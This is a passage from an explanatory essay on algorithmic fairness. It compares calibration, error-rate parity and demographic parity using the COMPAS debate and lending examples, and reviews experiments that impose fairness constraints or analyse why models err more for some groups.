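| Negative predictive value | 7/8 = 88% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Accuracy | 16/20 = 80% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Average score of people with heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people with tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor violates ten of the eleven metrics Hedden considers, all except calibration within groups. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50–50 and so harder to predict. Hedden regards the predictor as perfectly fair, and concludes that none of the ten metrics is necessary for fairness. The ten include equal positive predictive values, so the argument undercuts part of Northpointe's defence of COMPAS as well as ProPublica's charge.

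One objection is that no real case resembles this one. Rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect how coins land, whereas race can affect both the facts in a person's file and how that person behaves. Hedden accepts these differences but replies that a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fairness requires equal error rates. That is correct, but the example shows only that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness. Whether they do in a particular county depends on how its tool works and where its data came from.

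Another objection is that fairness is not at issue because predictions about coins harm nobody. Hedden answers that even if the example included payoffs that depended on the predictions, the predictor would still treat nobody differently because of their room. Hedden separates the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of its use, and suggests that the best remedy for an unjust result may be to change something other than the algorithm, such as bail rules or the tax code. If no other remedy is feasible, there may be good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and considers the debate over fair algorithms misguided.

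The philosopher Fabian Beigang tries to fix error rates as a measure of fairness by comparing only people who are alike in every respect except the protected trait. In the two-group example, we could match 20 high-risk and 50 low-risk people from each group. The court would then flag 8 of the 48 people with no new arrest in each group, and both groups would have a false positive rate of 17% and a PPV of 60%. This gives the right answer when everyone agrees which facts make two people alike, but with race people often disagree. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that protected traits such as race and sex are partly made up of the facts used for matching. If being steered away from mathematics is part of being a woman in a given society, comparing only men and women with mathematics degrees removes part of the difference under investigation.

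The coin example also provides little support for calibration, because the labels are correct by stipulation and calibration could not have failed. Hedden's argument for calibration is that if a score of 0.7 were stronger evidence of reoffending in one group than in another, officials who relied on it would be treating people differently because of their group. Hedden acknowledges that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

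### How a calibrated score can discriminate

In the original example, a dishonest court could favour group 2 and keep its scores calibrated by giving everyone in that group the group's average risk, 28%. With a threshold of 1/3, the court would then flag nobody in group 2, not even the 20 people whose risk is 60%. It would still flag all 50 people with the same risk in group 1.

Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this with redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people because of where they live. If a mostly Black neighbourhood has 100 applicants, 60 with a 10% chance of defaulting and 40 with a 40% chance, a bank that lends to anyone whose risk is below 15% should approve the 60. If the bank looks only at the neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history, it will give all 100 the average risk score of 22% and reject them. The scores are still calibrated by race as long as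 Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at similar rates. The bank also loses money by turning away good customers, which suggests that it has a motive other than profit or is incompetent.

A developer can cause the same harm by accident if they leave out a fact that would have distinguished safe borrowers from risky ones. The philosopher David Gray Grant describes a related problem called "evidentiary unfairness". Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts failure to repay, and disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict success, so a poor applicant who would repay may have no way to show it.

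Error rates can reveal what calibration misses here. About 78 of the 100 applicants would repay. A bank that used all the facts would approve 54 of those 78, or 69%, while the bank that looks only at the neighbourhood approves none. In the dishonest court, the false positive rates are 33% for group 1 and zero for group 2. An honest court's rates would also have differed, but by less.

### Error rates as evidence

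Several philosophers and legal scholars therefore treat unequal error rates as a reason to investigate. Fleisher does so in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, and argues that the main problems with such metrics come from misunderstanding what they are. Hedden accepts that violating any of the ten metrics might be some evidence of unfairness. Scholars disagree about how strong the evidence is and what it is evidence of.

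The legal scholar Deborah Hellman focuses on how officials weigh false positives against false negatives. Anyone who sets a threshold decides how many false positives are worth accepting to avoid one false negative, and in her view fairness requires the same trade-off for Black and white defendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she thinks a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives suggests that officials weighed the errors differently. The difference does not prove this, because the ratio also depends on the base rates.

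The ratio of false positives to false negatives can be misleading, as in the two-group example. The even-handed court has 20 false positives and 10 false negatives in group 1, a ratio of 2, and 8 false positives and 16 false negatives in group 2, a ratio of 0.5. The court that flagged 20 more low-risk people in group 2 has 24 false positives and 12 false negatives there, so its ratio is 2 in both groups. An auditor who relied on this ratio would suspect the even-handed court and clear the unfair one. Comparing PPV across groups would have exposed the unfair court, because its flags are correct 60% of the time in group 1 and 40% of the time in group 2.

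Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King use the same ratio for a different purpose. They hold that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about the members of each group, and they treat unequal ratios as prima facie evidence that the decision-maker does not. An agency can rebut this evidence by showing that it used one threshold and accurate scores, as the even-handed court could. The rebuttal would be less convincing from an agency that never checked whether its scores left out important facts about one group, because failing to check can itself show a lack of care.

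How strongly a gap in error rates suggests unfairness depends on how large a gap a fair tool would have produced. An auditor who can estimate each group's distribution of risk can calculate that expected gap and investigate the rest of the observed one. But an auditor who estimates the distributions from the tool's own scores will miss any facts the tool ignored. In the redlining example, an auditor who saw only the bank's scores would conclude that every applicant in the neighbourhood had a risk of 22%.

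Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for advantaged groups. In their view, people who use such a model reinforce existing injustice, especially if past injustice is the reason it performs badly. For example, a bank might have little credit history for Black applicants because banks refused to lend to their parents.

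This standard gives plausible answers in the cases above. The predictor is less accurate in room B, but nobody could improve it, and the people in room B are not disadvantaged. The bank that looks only at the neighbourhood fails to meet the standard because it could use income and credit history. The court in the two-group example meets it only if no further fact was reasonably available. The standard also favours collecting better information about the group with more errors.

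The standard doesn't specify how to measure accuracy. Corbett-Davies and Goel's model was slightly more accurate for Black defendants in Broward County than for white ones when measured by concordance, while COMPAS was slightly less accurate for Black defendants when measured by overall accuracy. Overall accuracy tends to be lower for groups whose base rate is nearer 50%, since their outcomes are harder to predict. The even-handed court is right about 70% of group 1 and 76% of group 2, although it knows as much about one group as the other. Lazar and Stone also need to explain when a burden on the advantaged group is unreasonable, and no metric defines this.

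### Which groups a score has to fit

Defenders of calibration often argue that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for every group. Hu objects that every person belongs to many groups, and a score calibrated between one pair of groups may not mean the same thing for others. COMPAS scores, for instance, were roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5.

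To see why this matters for an individual, suppose that 100 Black and 100 white defendants each have a score of 0.5, and that half of each group are women.

| | Men with a new arrest | Women with a new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| White defendants | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Total | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The score is calibrated by race, but a judge who wants to know what it means for a Black woman gets 50% from the figures for Black defendants and 40% from the figures for women. Age, neighbourhood and employment could each give a different number. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which goes back to John Venn in the nineteenth century. A person belongs to many classes with different probabilities, and choosing one of them requires an argument. Hu argues that those who say calibrated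 scores "mean the same thing" have assumed an answer without defending it. Adding "on average" does not help, because the average still has to be taken over some group.

No imperfect tool can be calibrated for every possible group because, as Hu points out, we could define a group consisting only of the people it got wrong. In the two-group example, the court flagged 20 people in group 1 whom police did not arrest again. All 20 had a score of 0.6, but their rate of new arrests was zero.

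That group can be identified only afterwards, so no judge could have used it. An agency could therefore require calibration only for groups that officials can identify in advance and that matter socially. Benjamin Eva, who proposed base rate tracking, likewise expects people to care mainly about groups such as those defined by race and sex. This rule is sensible in practice, but it changes the justification for calibration. The agency would be protecting certain groups because of their history or legal status, and could no longer claim that the score had one true meaning for each person. Even a short list of groups can create conflicts, because removing certain forms of bias for one way of grouping people can make it impossible to remove them for another, as Stewart shows in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* (2022).

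Hu's objection applies to any metric that compares groups and claims to establish fairness to individuals, not just to calibration. A defendant might belong to one group with a high false positive rate and another with a low one. Hu argues that simplified examples hide this problem. In Hedden's example, each coin has a single true probability printed on it, so there is no need to choose which group to use.

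Base rate tracking compares groups' average scores with their base rates. It is based on what Eva calls a "natural intuition" that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. Hedden's example is not a counterexample to this proposal, since the average score and the base rate are both 50% in each room. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia gives airport security as a counterexample to the intuition. Everyone's bags are scanned, although some travellers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and many people think this is fair because it ignores differences in risk.

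Bad scores can also satisfy base rate tracking easily. In the two-group example, the court could swap the scores in group 1, giving 0.2 to everyone whose risk is 60% and 0.6 to everyone whose risk is 20%. The average score would still equal the base rate of 0.4, so the scores would satisfy base rate tracking even though the higher-risk people got the lower scores. Base rate tracking therefore cannot be sufficient for fairness, and it conflicts with balance, as calibration does. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes another condition weaker than calibration, called spanning, which can be satisfied together with equalized odds in nontrivial cases.

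### What lay people judge to be discriminatory

If experts cannot agree on a metric, one option is to ask the people the tools will affect. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Half considered predictions of crime, and half considered predictions of skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people with their race, sex and true outcome, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory and explained why. A program selected up to 20 questions for each participant to work out which of four metrics best matched that person's choices.

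The researchers had preregistered predictions that most people would favour equal false positive or false negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine, but both predictions were wrong.

| Metric that matched the participant's choices | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal overall error rates | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false discovery rates | 2% | 0% |
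| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| None with confidence | 14% | 24% |

The preference for demographic parity was similar among men and women, and among liberals (80%) and conservatives (74%). This preference conflicts with most of the philosophical arguments, since even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity when base rates differ. One participant raised this problem, asking whether it is "discriminatory to predict correctly."

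The study's design may have favoured this result. To judge demographic parity, participants need only see who received which prediction, while the other metrics require comparing predictions with outcomes for several groups at once. Srivastava and colleagues tested this explanation by showing the calculated metrics to 20 more participants in each scenario. In the crime scenario, 17 of the 20 still matched demographic parity, but only 9 did in the skin cancer scenario. That is less than the majority the paper claims, so the difficulty of the task may explain part of the finding.

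The four options in the main experiment did not include the false positive rate or calibration. When the researchers removed demographic parity and added other metrics, they could not confidently match most participants to any metric. The sample was also unusual, since about 74% of participants were liberal, compared with 33% of the US population, and 67% were between 25 and 40. The participants also had nothing at stake.

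A separate survey asked people to choose between accuracy and equality. One algorithm was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, another for 90% of women and 92% of men, and a third for 86% of both. More people chose the most accurate algorithm when the stakes were high, as with skin cancer or jail time, than when they were low, as with flu symptoms or bail. The third algorithm was the least accurate for both sexes, so anyone who chose it was willing to accept lower accuracy for everyone for the sake of equality.

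People's preferences depend on the question they are asked. Srivastava and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Saxena and others in which participants judged ways of dividing loan money between individual applicants. Participants preferred to make each applicant's chance of approval proportional to the chance that the applicant was the best choice, a rule that resembles calibration. So people who object to unequal flag rates between groups may still want decisions about individuals to reflect the evidence.

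*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticises such studies because they are presented as purely descriptive but assume that people are good judges of fairness. A majority can be wrong about fairness, and may be especially likely to err when a short task hides the consequences of their choice. The participants did not learn that demographic parity could mean detaining low-risk defendants in one group or leaving patients in another without treatment. Researchers would need to show people those consequences to find out whether they endorse demographic parity itself. Surveys can still show whether the public would accept a tool and which disparities its owner will have to explain.

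## Benchmark experiments that impose a metric

Developers can build a model that satisfies a chosen metric whether or not the metric is a good definition of fairness. Hundreds of papers have proposed ways to build one. Researchers usually take a public dataset, train an ordinary model and one constrained to satisfy the metric on some of the records, and compare the two models' accuracy and gaps between groups on the rest.

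### Changing the data, the training or the scores

Reweighting changes the data. It gives each training record a weight that depends on the person's group and outcome:

weight = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

With ProPublica's counts, reweighting gives Black defendants with a new arrest a weight of 0.91 and white defendants with one a weight of 1.18. For those with no new arrest, the weights are 1.10 for Black defendants and 0.88 for white defendants. The weighted base rate is then 47% in both groups, so the learning algorithm is less likely to treat race as a sign of risk. Reweighting works with many learning algorithms, but changing the data can destroy patterns that help prediction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that such methods often come with no strong guarantee about how much accuracy the model will lose.

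Adversarial training changes the training objective. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes the version by Zhang and others, in which developers train a second model to guess each person's group from the first model's prediction, and penalise the first model whenever the second guesses well. If the second model cannot beat chance, the predictions contain no usable information about the group, which amounts to demographic parity.

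The last option is to leave the model unchanged and apply a different threshold to each group's scores. An agency can do this even if a vendor built the model and keeps its workings secret, but it must know each person's group when it decides, which the law may forbid. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined software projects on GitHub and found that 37.9% changed the data and 17.2% adjusted the predictions.

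### Equalized odds from a finished score

The standard way to adjust scores after a model has produced them comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). A developer needs only past scores, group membership and outcomes to set the thresholds.

Suppose a bank scores two groups of 200 applicants, and in each group 100 would repay and 100 would default. A flag here means approval, so the true positive rate is the share of repayers approved and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters approved.

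| Threshold | Group 1: repayers approved | Group 1: defaulters approved | Group 2: repayers approved | Group 2: defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 10% | 45% | 15% |
| Low | 90% | 25% | 80% | 40% |

The score is less informative about group 2. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the low threshold is better for both groups, with 35 mistakes in group 1 and 60 in group 2. The bank can then equalise the error rates in five steps.

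1. Plot the points of each group's ROC curve (true against false positive rates), including the two extremes, approving nobody (0% and 0%) and approving everyone (100% and 100%).
2. Join each group's points with straight lines. The bank can reach any point on a line by choosing at random between the thresholds at its ends. For example, using the high threshold for half of group 1 and the low one for the other half would approve 80% of repayers and 17.5% of defaulters. The area between these lines and the diagonal contains every useful pair of rates the bank can reach for that group.
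3. Find where the groups' areas overlap. Here group 2's area lies entirely inside group 1's, so the overlap is group 2's area.
4. Choose the point in the overlap where mistakes cost least. With equal costs, this is group 2's low threshold, which approves 80% of repayers and 40% of defaulters.
5. Bring every group to that point. Group 2 keeps its low threshold. In group 1, the bank approves everyone above the high threshold and a random third of everyone else. This approves 70% + 30%/3 = 80% of repayers and 10% + 90%/3 = 40% of defaulters.

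Both groups now have the same error rates, but mistakes in group 1 have risen from 35 to 60, while group 2 still has 60. Under equalized odds, the bank must classify everyone as badly as the group its score fits worst. Equal opportunity adds far fewer mistakes because only the repayers' approval rates have to match. The bank could approve 80% of repayers and 17.5% of defaulters in group 1, for an average of 37.5 mistakes. With a finely graded score, it could do this using one fixed threshold per group, without randomness.

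Hardt and colleagues consider the loss useful because it falls on the company rather than the badly predicted group, and only the company can invest in better predictions. In the example, however, the company does not bear the whole loss, because ten more people in group 1 who would have repaid are refused loans. The paper recommends the adjustment only when better data and features are no longer an option.

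The original test by Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They imagined a lender that breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so the lender loses 4.6 times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
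|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each race | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

A single threshold for everyone made Black people who would not default much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who would not default. Equalized odds removed that gap, but reliable borrowers of every race were slightly less likely to qualify than under equal opportunity. The scores are more than twenty years old and the lender is hypothetical, so these percentages are poor estimates of what either metric would cost a bank today.

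### Comparing methods at the same gap

Many later papers reported more accurate ways to equalise error rates. Cruz and Hardt (*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, 2023) argue that two mistakes made those comparisons unreliable. Researchers often started from different underlying models, so a new method could appear more accurate because its initial scores were better. They also compared methods that left a small gap in error rates between groups with threshold adjustments that left none.

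Cruz and Hardt corrected the first mistake by "unprocessing" each constrained model, which means choosing new group thresholds purely for accuracy. This showed how good the model's underlying scores were. To correct the second, they wrote a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. They then trained 11,000 models on US census surveys and a survey of medical spending. In every test, adjusting the thresholds of the single most accurate model matched or beat all the other methods at the same gap, within the margin of error. On three of the five census tasks, that model had been trained with a fairness method, so the method's advantage came from more accurate scores.

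This contradicts *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, which states that changing the training objective typically gives the best trade-off. Cruz and Hardt have the stronger evidence for error rates and tabular data, but they did not test images or text. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared the three approaches on artificial records generated to protect privacy. Changing the training objective preserved accuracy but reduced disparities less than the other two did. Because the approaches left different disparities, the result does not show which would be most accurate at the same level of disparity.

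### Eight settings, 2026

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a threshold-adjusting program from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn in eight settings, imposing demographic parity in one set of runs and equalized odds in another. The table gives the largest gap between any two groups, in percentage points, for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. For equalized odds, the figure is the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

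| Data | Groups | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 85.7 → 57.1 | 100 → 65.9 |
| US incomes | Race | 30.2 → 37.3 | 76.7 → 41.7 |
| Law students, race used as an input | Race | 35.1 → 3.0 | 52.8 → 0.7 |
| Law students, race not used as an input | Race | 34.2 → 1.4 | 51.8 → 1.6 |
| Use of health care | Race | 9.2 → 1.3 | 5.6 → 3.9 |
| School maths results | Sex | 23.7 → 21.5 | 31.4 → 11.4 |
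| Consumer loans | Income | 2.4 → 1.8 | 5.3 → 4.9 |
| Farm loans | Business type | 0.9 → 3.1 | 7.3 → 17.7 |

The two law-student rows use the same records, so there are seven independent sources. Across all the models tested, imposing demographic parity narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had exceeded 20 points. It widened the gap in the other 5, but these failures came from how Narla measured the gaps and set the thresholds.

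Four of them, in the COMPAS and income data, were due to tiny groups. The COMPAS test records included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. A group of one has a flag rate of either 0% or 100%, so one prediction can determine the largest gap. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 test records, the gap narrowed for all six COMPAS and income models. With gradient boosting, it fell from 36 to 20 points for COMPAS and from 30 to 8 for incomes. Leaving out small groups makes the measurement more stable, but then nobody is checking how the model treats them.

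The fifth failure involved a random forest, another method based on decision trees, that predicted school results. Narla had chosen its thresholds using the same records that trained it. The forest had fitted those records perfectly, so its scores for them were a poor guide to its scores for new students. The gap between boys and girls grew from 24 to 36 points. When Narla instead held back a quarter of the training records from the forest and chose the thresholds on those, the gap fell to under 1 point. The same change reversed a failure in the health data, but it made the improvements for the other two kinds of model smaller in both datasets.

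Imposing demographic parity also widened the gap in three of the four cases where the gap had been below 5 points, and neither check explained these increases. They were small, though, and the largest left a gap of only 3.1 points. The original gaps were also small partly because the loan models predicted default for so few people. Gradient boosting flagged under 4% of consumer borrowers, but it flagged the poorest quarter 2.8 times as often as the richest. After the adjustment, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, twice the true rate. Narla sensibly advises checking the original disparity before adjusting a model, but four cases from two loan datasets are too few to establish a cut-off.

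### Why estimates of the accuracy cost differ

Accuracy losses in Narla's experiments range from almost nothing to 16 percentage points. On the law-student records, when race was not an input, the demographic parity gap fell by 96% to 97% for all three models, but accuracy fell by 15.9 points for gradient boosting and 1.0 point for the random forest. Accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points on the health data and by at most 3.5 points on the COMPAS and income data.

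Some of this loss of accuracy comes from a change in how the thresholds were chosen. The original models used the software's default threshold, while the adjusted ones used thresholds that maximised *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. If 90% of students pass an exam, predicting that everyone passes is 90% accurate but has a balanced accuracy of only 50%. A developer who switches to maximising balanced accuracy can therefore lose accuracy without imposing any fairness metric. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would require an unconstrained model that also maximised balanced accuracy, which the study did not include.

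Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, used the same goal before and after the adjustment and found almost no loss of accuracy. They studied programmes that can help only a fixed number of people. A Kansas county could offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail, and El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students most likely to drop out in one region. The other two cases were housing inspections in San Jose, California, and a hypothetical service for US teachers seeking donations.

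The researchers measured accuracy by precision (PPV) and fairness by equal opportunity. The original models fell well short of this fairness standard. In Kansas, the true positive rate was about 50% higher for white people than for others. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each group using records from one period, then tested the thresholds on a later period. The disparities shrank substantially, and average precision changed by less than 1 percentage point in all four settings.

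A fixed number of places helps explain this. Suppose an agency moves 50 of its 500 places from people with a 45% chance of needing help to people in another group with a 42% chance. It can expect to reach 1.5 fewer people in need, which lowers precision by 0.3 percentage points. The loss is small because people just above and just below the cut-off have similar chances of needing help.

The hypothetical lender had no fixed number of loans to give out. To equalise approval rates among reliable borrowers, it had to move its thresholds away from the break-even point. Loans just below that point lose very little, but the losses per loan grow as the threshold falls further. Equalized odds cost the lender even more because it constrains two rates, which prevented the lender from using its more accurate predictions about white applicants.

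Rodolfa and colleagues expect fairness adjustments to lose more precision in programmes that can help more people, or where the data predict much better for one group than another, but they did not establish this. In Kansas, precision was essentially unchanged at every programme size they tried. Their results are good evidence against assuming that fairness must greatly reduce precision, but they apply to one metric and to programmes that provide help, not to detention or lending.

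### Levelling down

In the bank example, the random approvals in group 1 did not help group 2. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down, which means making one group worse off solely to close a gap, without helping the other group.

They illustrate it with a cancer-screening model that misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital could lower the threshold for Black patients, accepting more false alarms to catch more cancers. At some point there would be too many false alarms to lower it further, and part of the gap might remain. The hospital could close the rest by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". The model would then satisfy equal opportunity, but doctors would miss more cancers among white patients and find no more among Black patients.

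Developers can lower one group's rate without intending to. A parity metric requires two groups' rates to match but does not set their level, so developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing the predictions that the model is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some of these uncertain predictions. The most accurate solution therefore tends to raise the lower rate and reduce the higher one. Studies often report only the remaining gap, so readers can't tell which group gained and which lost.

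Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, reported each group's rates separately. They tested eight methods on 32 tasks, each with data divided into two groups, making 256 combinations of method and task. The share of people given the favourable prediction rose in the disadvantaged group in 164 combinations and fell in 8. In the advantaged group, it rose in 19 and fell in 133. With the method of Hardt and colleagues, the average true positive rate rose from 60.5% to 63.1% in the disadvantaged group and fell from 70.4% to 66.0% in the advantaged group.

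Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum and contrast it with earlier research on images, where most methods made predictions worse for every group. But another of their experiments suggests that the advantaged group's losses were often unnecessary. When they applied the best-performing method only to disadvantaged groups, those groups still gained, the others lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same. The share of all people given the favourable prediction was only about 1 percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone.

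Whether a loss is unnecessary depends on whether places are limited. A hospital can find cancers in one group without missing them in another. The Kansas programme had only 500 places, so it could not offer more to one group without offering fewer to the rest. The objection from Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore does not apply there. Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept that levelling down can be justified as a temporary protest. For example, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing any marriage licences until the dispute over same-sex marriage was resolved.

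An alternative to requiring equal rates is to set a minimum rate for every group. On US income data, raising the minimum selection rate raised the lower group's rate until it matched the other group's, without reducing the other group's rate. For the same gap between groups, this method usually loses more accuracy than requiring equal rates. The reported results cover only the training records, because results on new records were too noisy to read clearly, so it is uncertain how well the method works in practice.

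Parity between large groups can also hide losses within them. Baumann's *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) identifies cases where constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

### What benchmarks leave out

The same few datasets recur across these experiments. Chen and colleagues drew all their tasks from five, including COMPAS and a German credit dataset, both of which Cruz and Hardt refused to use. The German data cover only 1,000 people, date from 1973 to 1975, and have coding problems that make it impossible to recover a person's sex. Chen and colleagues nevertheless used the German data to compare men and women, as did Mittelstadt and colleagues in one of their demonstrations of levelling down.

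Benchmarks also treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and others that adjusted hiring data so that each group had the same base rate. The resulting model seemed to reach parity by the usual metrics. The researchers then tested it on data from audit studies, which compare how employers respond to similar applicants from different groups, and found a disparity of about 10%.

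Even reliable outcome data may not show why a disparity exists. Hardt and colleagues describe two lenders. One raises or lowers scores according to a proxy for race, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. The other considers only wealth, which differs by race and directly affects repayment. They prove that the scores, groups and outcomes can have the same statistical pattern in both cases, so no metric calculated from them could distinguish the two lenders.

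Nobody acts on the predictions in a benchmark, but a real caseworker may follow a flag more readily for some people than for others. San Jose tested its housing model for four months in 2017. Rodolfa and colleagues report that the trial confirmed the model's accuracy, but they don't report whether adjusting the thresholds changed which tenants got safer homes.

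## Experiments on why models err more for some groups

A developer who knows why a model makes more errors about one group may be able to reduce those errors without making anyone else's predictions worse. The model may fit that group's training records badly, or it may fit them well but not fit the people an agency later applies it to.

### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides a group's average error into three parts. In the thought experiment behind this division, a model is trained many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, and every version scores the same person.

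- Noise is the error that even the ideal score would make, because the recorded facts do not settle the outcome.
- Bias is the error that comes from the gap between the ideal score and the average score across versions. The word has its statistical meaning here and does not imply prejudice.
- Variance is the error that comes from the scatter of the versions' scores around their average.

For squared error, the three parts simply add up. Suppose people with a certain defendant's record have a 40% chance of a new arrest, and half the versions give the defendant a score of 0.4 while the other half give 0.6. The noise is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The average score is 0.5, so the bias is (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01, and the variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The expected squared error is therefore 0.26. Averaging each part over everyone in a group gives N, B and V, and the difference in error between two groups is

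(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂).

False positive and false negative rates split up in a similar way, with extra weights on some terms. Each part has its own remedy.

| Part that differs | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit both groups, such as a straight line through a curved pattern | A more flexible model |
| Variance | Few records from one group, or very varied ones, with a flexible model | More records from that group |
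| Noise | The recorded facts predict the outcome less well in one group | New facts that distinguish its members |

If the groups differ only in noise, a developer can close the gap only by collecting new facts or by adding bias or variance. In the bank example from the previous section, approving random applicants from the better-predicted group closed the gap by adding variance. Chen, Johansson and Sontag think this makes sense only when the model is close to ideal and nobody can measure anything more.

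### Three attempts to find the cause

Developers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled records, but noise and bias are hard to tell apart. They can get partial information by training on larger and larger samples and fitting a learning curve, error = αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of records and δ is the error that remains however large n becomes.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag used 32,561 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with a random forest that did not take sex as an input. The model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men, a difference that could be due to chance. It wrongly predicted a high income for 11% of lower-earning men and 3% of lower-earning women. Increasing the training records from 1,000 to 10,000 cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited records gave a gap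 of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and about 8 in false positive rates. The measured gap in false positive rates was already about 8 points, so more records of the same kind would probably not reduce it.

Noise may explain much of what remains. By one estimate, even an ideal model would get between 10% and 19% of predictions about men wrong, compared with 4% to 7% for women. Another method gave a range of 0.1% to 4% for men, which doesn't overlap with the first, so the only finding with any credibility is that the error would be higher for men. Part of the difference comes from base rates, since outside management 26% of men and 9% of women had high incomes.

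To decide which new facts to collect, the researchers looked for sets of people with especially unequal errors. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. The researchers suggested dividing the management category more finely but did not test whether this would help.

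Their second dataset contained clinical notes on 25,879 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, which they used to predict deaths in hospital. White patients made up 71% of the dataset but did not have the most accurate predictions, so a group's size alone did not determine its error. Error rates for Hispanic and Black patients were very different, although their death rates were similar, at 10.3% and 10.9%. Some gaps between groups shrank as the training set grew. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. That range may be exaggerated, because the researchers picked out cancer from 50 topics in the notes and some groups were small. Only about 570 patients in the whole dataset were Asian.

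In the third dataset, a model predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. Its mean squared error was 0.36 for books by women and 0.22 for books by men. The learning curves suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented sex could eliminate the gap. Chen, Johansson and Sontag conclude that more data is often enough to improve fairness, which fits the book reviews but not the false positives in the income data.

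They also trained a separate model for each group, which increased errors for both groups because each model had fewer records to learn from. A richer model therefore helps only if there is enough data to train it.

*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that random errors in an input can hurt one group more than another even if they are equally large in both. Suppose an outcome equals some trait, which averages 4 in a group that makes up two thirds of the population and 1 in the rest, for an overall average of 3. If developers can measure the trait only roughly, least squares fits a flatter line, which pulls every prediction towards 3. With a slope of 0.8 instead of 1, the average prediction is 3.8 for the larger group, which is 0.2 too low, and 1.4 for the smaller group, which is 0.4 too high. More records with the same measurement errors would not change this,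 but measuring the trait more accurately would reduce both errors.

Prediction errors can also hide a disparity from the people trying to remove it. Suppose an agency divides one unit of aid between two people from different groups, and predicts that a full unit would be worth 2 to the first and 3 to the second. To equalise the predicted benefits, it gives the first person 60% and the second 40%, for a predicted benefit of 1.2 each. If a full unit is really worth 3 to both, their true benefits are 1.8 and 1.2. Osei (2026), in *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, simulated a larger version of this problem using US census incomes. Equalising the groups' average predicted benefit still left 34% of the original disparity in true benefit in California and 36% in Texas. In artificial data, the average gap was about the same whether 500 or 8,000 people shared the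 budget, because adding people did not improve the predictions.

### When base rates change after training

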